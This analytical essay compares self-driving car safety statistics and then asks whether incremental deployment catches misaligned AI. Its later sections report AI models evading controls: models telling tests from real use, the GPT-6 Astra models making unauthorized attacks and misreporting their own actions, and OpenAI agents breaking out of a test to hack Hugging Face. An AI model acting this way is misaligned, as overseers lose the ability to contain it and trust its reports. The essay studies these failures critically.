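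The two studies differ most on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Comparing only injury crashes narrows the gap, since IIHS's figures for those show a reduction of about 76%. The human benchmarks also differ. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high, mainly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets where its cars drive.

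Waymo's approach is better suited to a taxi fleet in a dense city, but it depends more on modeling. Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers on either benchmark, so that finding is secure. The exact percentage is much less certain, and "82% fewer" is one reasonable estimate.

The IIHS method has a weakness because the companies write the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort 2,450 such crashes and found that the written descriptions often left out important facts recorded elsewhere on the same form. For example, in about 18% of the crashes with an air bag deployment, the description never mentioned it and made the crash sound too minor to involve the police. IIHS avoided that particular error by counting every crash with a recorded deployment.

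The Jang study compared the mix of crashes rather than their frequency, so it didn't need mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes among driverless cars from all companies than among human drivers. This fits Waymo's table, but the mix of crashes can't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

### Empty cars, newer cars and other companies

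Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes serious enough to compare with human ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human crashes. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with a deployment fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, because empty cars make Waymo's crashes look less harmful but can't explain why it has so few of them.

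Waymo's cars are also newer than average. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, it still had 86% and 90% fewer.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for judging whether roads get safer when robotaxis replace typical drivers, but Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Alert, sober drivers would be a harder benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

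Waymo's results also don't apply to other companies or places. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, though Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles there.

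Outsiders can't yet run the IIHS comparison for other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### What the data show about deaths

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars, but that is weak evidence that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the study's rate for human drivers, cars would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A driverless fleet with that same rate would have had a 33% chance of being in none.

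The same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Zero or one over that distance would be statistically significant evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference, and it includes deaths in its other categories instead of publishing a separate rate. The large drop in serious injuries suggests that deaths are probably lower too, but Waymo has not shown this directly.

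Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't cover deaths from mistakes that only software would make, because those crashes don't appear in records of human driving.

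### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has made similar claims for FSD on much weaker evidence. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk showed a chart with the words "85% less crashes". Reuters investigated these statistics in May 2026, and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited its findings in a letter to NHTSA the next month.

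According to the letter, Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' air bags deployed, then compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. In many of those towing crashes, no air bag deploys. If air bags deployed in only half of them, a fleet no safer than average would appear to have half as many crashes. The federal data include a category for air bag deployments, which Tesla could have used.

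Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. Swiss Re's results suggest that age explains little of the tenfold difference, because newer cars driven by people have only about 15% to 20% fewer claims than average.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers toward a ditch and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't attribute the crash to FSD. Tesla also acknowledges in its safety report that its data may miss some crashes. Any missing crashes would lower Tesla's count but not the national crash count.

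Even with these problems corrected, Tesla's figure would describe FSD together with a human supervisor. Drivers prevent some of its crashes and choose when to turn it on. If they use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, or take over when traffic gets difficult, FSD drives the easier miles. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how Tesla's robotaxis will perform unsupervised. The 40% figure that Tesla quoted after 2017 also depended on which miles NHTSA counted.

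Waymo's comparison has weaknesses too, but the company publishes its mileage in each city and a list of its crashes, so others can redo the calculation. Tesla redacts the crash descriptions that IIHS needed for its study. The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage, the data behind their safety claims, and dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash.

### A safe average can hide a dangerous fault

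Suppose Waymo's software had a fault that injured someone once every 5 million miles. The fault would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. At 4 million miles a week, the fault would cause about 40 injury crashes a year. But the fleet would have three or four injury crashes in a typical week instead of about three, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance.

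Sorting crashes by type helps, but it leaves few crashes of each type. IIHS counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, 19% more than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The confidence interval ran from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo later counted nine injury crashes, against 65 expected, which is much more reassuring about cyclists in general. But that total might not reveal a fault that appears only in specific situations, such as when a cyclist overtakes a turning car on the inside.

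Some dangerous behavior doesn't affect the crash rate. Former Tesla workers who labeled video from its cars told Reuters about near misses with children and about a car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. They also entered freeway work zones, but Waymo's crash-rate comparison leaves out freeways. To measure the school-bus fault, Waymo would have to count how often its cars meet a stopped bus and how often they wrongly pass it, because a rate per mile mostly reflects driving with no school bus in sight.

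## Whether incremental deployment catches misaligned behaviour

Test driving can't rule out rare faults, and a low crash rate can hide them, so self-driving car companies depend on finding and correcting faults after release. Developers of general AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, defend the same practice under the name "iterative deployment".

### What the developers argue

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), OpenAI writes that it once expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could learn little from weaker systems except the habit of caution, and the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather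 than opposes safety", because researchers find out how a model fails and how people misuse it, and society gets time to adapt.

OpenAI says that if the risks outweigh the benefits, it may limit a model to trusted users, confine it to a restricted setting, or release only the tools that the model has produced.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) supports the argument with the example of a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company had made available only for limited internal use, under monitoring. The model sometimes got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's tests had not predicted this, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks.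 It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, then restored limited access.

The argument needs five premises, most of which OpenAI leaves unstated:

1. Dangerous behavior appears in a small release first.
2. Somebody recognizes it and reports it.
3. The developer then stops or corrects the system.
4. The correction holds.
5. The harm done in the meantime is bearable and reversible.

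All five roughly held in OpenAI's example. They held much less often for cars.

### Danger at small scale

In October 2021, a Tesla update that caused false braking reached only a limited group of owners, who noticed the fault within hours. By contrast, Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in an update after the company had finished its cautious early stages of deployment, when its fleet was already driving about 2 million miles a week.

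A small release can also miss rare situations. According to Cruise, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before one dragged a woman in San Francisco. The precautions that make an early stage safe can hide faults too. After the Tempe crash, Uber drove its cars around a one-mile loop at 25 mph, which couldn't reveal how they would behave on a fast road.

The best defense of this premise is that common faults do appear early. Pony.ai discovered its shutdown problem with three cars. A company that started with a full-sized fleet would encounter its common and rare faults together. A rare fault may also be harmless the first time. When a Zoox robotaxi began to move beside a fallen scooter rider, it didn't touch the rider, and Zoox could fix the software before anyone got hurt that way. But Cruise had a similar fault, and the first known case was the dragging,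 so limiting the number of cars doesn't let a developer control how bad the first accident will be.

### Noticing and reporting

Companies have sometimes found misaligned behaviour through their own monitoring. Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing more school buses, and Zoox searched its logs and found 62 needless lane crossings. But Tesla's rolling stops would not have shown up as errors, because the cars were doing what Tesla wanted.

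Staff can recognize a danger without the company telling regulators or stopping its tests. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but California's DMV learned of it from another agency. At Uber, Robbie Miller's warning reached the executives, but testing continued until Elaine Herzberg's death.

Defenders of incremental deployment can reply that laboratory tests would have missed many of these faults. To find Cruise's fault, engineers would have had to imagine another car throwing a pedestrian into their own car's path. Deployment, together with reports from outsiders, did reveal faults. A television station and a school district drew attention to Waymo's school-bus fault, and most of the reports that led NHTSA to investigate Full Self-Driving's traffic violations were complaints.

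That reply is strong when a fault first appears but much weaker afterward. Once Cruise had described its fault in a public recall, any robotaxi company could have laid a dummy beside a stationary car and checked that the car stayed still. Zoox's car made a similar mistake a year and a half later. Waymo could have tested its new software beside a stopped school bus, though it would have had to suspect that a general change to prediction made the test worth repeating. Nobody needed a test to catch Tesla's rolling stop, because anyone who read its seven conditions would have known what the feature did.

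Outside reporting also isn't something the developer provides. It comes from parents, firefighters and other drivers, most of whom never agreed to take part.

### Stopping

Self-driving car companies have stopped fastest when dangerous incidents happened close together. Waymo left the freeways the day after seven of its cars drove into closed lanes, but in October 2026 it kept driving on freeways through several incidents spread over weeks. Cruise refused to ground its fleet after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Tesla did not recall Autopilot over its weak checks on driver attention until more than seven years after Joshua Brown's death.

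A halt can also cause harm. Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, so passengers who go back to human drivers face more risk. This is a good reason not to ground a whole fleet over a narrow fault, but a poor reason to refuse a narrow restriction, such as the pause of a few hours on school days that Austin's schools asked for.

Whether incremental deployment works depends heavily on whether a company must show that its system is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 account leaned toward releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's text is less one-sided than that, since it says the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes. But Brundage's worry is reasonable, because Cruise's leaders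 kept their self-driving cars running when they thought the data didn't justify stopping them, and rare faults seldom produce much data until they have hurt several people.

### Fixes that hold

Most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA counted happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the June update. NHTSA also knew of 20 crashes in Teslas that already had the Autopilot remedy.

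Engineers can more reliably correct a behavior that they programmed deliberately. Tesla could switch off the rolling stop, and Uber could delete the one-second pause before emergency braking. It's much harder to make software rank its goals correctly in a situation that takes many forms. A row of cones, a sign at a ramp, or a police car weaving across the freeway can each signal a closed lane, and a correction that works for one may not work for the others.

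Further deployment may reveal a failed fix just as it reveals other faults, and each round may leave fewer behind. Waymo may well have reduced the rate of both mistakes, though it hasn't published enough to show it. But a company that believes in its fix usually lifts the restriction too, as Waymo did when it returned to the freeways. If the fix is bad, people on the road are exposed to the fault before it is discovered.

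### The harm in the meantime

The deaths of Herzberg and Jeremy Banner were irreversible. Banner died in a crash much like the one that had killed Brown almost three years earlier.

Waymo can best justify the risk to the public, because its fleet, despite its faults, has a low crash rate and has probably spared many people from injury. Uber can't make that case because it sold its program without ever launching a driverless service. The public has to accept the risk before anyone knows whether a program will turn out like Waymo's or like Uber's.

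The harm from self-driving cars is limited because a crash injures only the people near it and the company can park every car that night. This limit may matter more than anything else when applying the argument to other kinds of AI.

### What carries over to general AI systems

OpenAI says it borrows its layered safeguards from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. With this approach, an accident happens only if every layer fails. If three safeguards each independently miss one failure in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the failures that get past one safeguard also get past the others, all three will miss one in ten.

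Uber's layers in Tempe were not independent, because trust in its software weakened both of the others, Volvo's automatic braking and the operator's attention.

Unlike a car, which doesn't drive better because an inspector is watching, a misaligned AI model that could tell a test from real use might behave well in tests and under monitoring, then differently elsewhere. It could therefore defeat several layers of safeguards at once, and a clean record in a small, closely watched release would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a large one.

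Some models can apparently tell, at least some of the time, when they are being tested. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale. The model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it had stated that some of its targets were real. The model behaved badly while being tested, so these tests don't show it hiding bad behavior, but its apparent awareness of the simulation would have made a good result harder to interpret.

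Bystanders are another safeguard that AI developers mostly lack. A taxi's dashboard camera filmed Uber's Volvo running a red light, which was evidence that the cars weren't ready. Outsiders can't see a model working on a company's servers, so they often have to wait for the developer to tell them what happened. According to Jackson, OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. Cruise also left regulators uninformed, but San Francisco's officials had seen the video, so someone could tell the regulators.

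Shared software also makes failures happen together. Two Waymos hit the same towed truck within minutes because both had made the same wrong prediction. Copies of an AI model also share the same flaws. A developer can start new copies far faster than a carmaker can build cars, so there may have been thousands of failures by the time someone recognizes the first.

Some of those failures will be impossible to undo. In one incident OpenAI described in July, the long-running model was supposed to post results internally but published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a programming contest cite it. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small model, but OpenAI couldn't have taken it back if it had been dangerous. The company lists possible harms from AI that range from affecting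 one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and developers can't wait for a harm that severe to happen before learning how to prevent it.

New AI models also change more than new driving software does. An updated car still weighs about two tons and drives on the same streets, while a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Earlier OpenAI models usually gave up when they met a restriction, so their better record partly reflected a lack of persistence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before certain large training runs continue. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

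This is a serious problem for the argument OpenAI made in 2025. Models may become more useful at a steady pace while some dangerous abilities appear abruptly. In that case, a long series of small releases could go well and still provide little evidence about the next model. OpenAI conceded something similar in its 2025 account, which described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

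AI developers can test their systems much more easily than car companies can. A robotaxi fleet may have to drive for months before it meets a rare fault, but an AI developer can copy a model and run it through thousands of simulated tasks at once, without putting anyone in danger. Developers can also read the text that many models produce while working through a problem. In one of OpenAI's July examples, the model wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was getting around a security control. Waymo had no such explanation from its cars when they drove past school buses.

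OpenAI used this advantage when it replayed a small set of the tasks in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Uber similarly ran the data from the Tempe crash through its corrected software. Both replays are good evidence that a known failure had become less likely, but they couldn't reveal new kinds of failure. OpenAI also noted that its model did not always repeat the original behavior, so a replay without misbehavior doesn't prove that the fix prevented it.

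Incremental deployment should catch faults that a model shows openly about as well as it catches faults in self-driving cars. It is much less reliable for behavior that a model conceals or that appears only when the model gains a new ability, and AI developers have more reason than carmakers to worry about both.

### How AI laboratories paused in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down,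 early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety rules.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI agents can expose the public to harm before their release, since no customer was using the agents involved. A carmaker can test on a closed course where a fault can't reach a stranger, but an AI developer's test is closed only if the computer system around it contains the agents. OpenAI now has at least a written plan for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

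On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and another of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

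Here, testing caught misaligned behavior before the public had access, which no car company managed in the cases above. The second test is especially important because a developer that relies on watching its models will find it harder to correct one that misreports what it has done.

OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the rest of its business. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. Jackson noted that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for future versions and work on the safety problems. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This resembles Waymo's decision to leave the freeways but keep driving in the cities. Waymo could separate the two fairly cleanly, because a car on a city street can't enter a closed freeway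 lane. It's harder to be sure that a fault in one version of an AI model is absent from another version built on the same base.

Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but thought it negligent to let any private company make it. The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer event, and some users promised to switch to its rival Anthropic. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model.

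Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If so, Anthropic acted earlier than any of the car companies, which halted only after incidents on the road.

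Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also paused model launches and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

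Research and development continued, which limits how much time the delay buys. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thought the forecasting model somewhat underestimated the effect. The group expected the 14-day wait to help more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. These forecasts are very uncertain, but whatever the exact numbers, a company that delays one training run can still make progress through its other work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic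 was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to fix something, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have paused anyway, and another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. Mowshowitz (2026) complained more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards were "still woefully inadequate" and that by racing to build superintelligence it induced others to race too.

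Neither company wants to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day. Lifland's group instead recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. The car companies' record can't settle that dispute, because no robotaxi company had to worry that stopping its cars would let a hostile government develop a dangerous technology first.

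The self-driving record is relevant to who should decide when a pause ends. Amodei has proposed that governments should be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. For now, Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Waymo similarly decided for itself in June that its cars were ready to return to the freeways.
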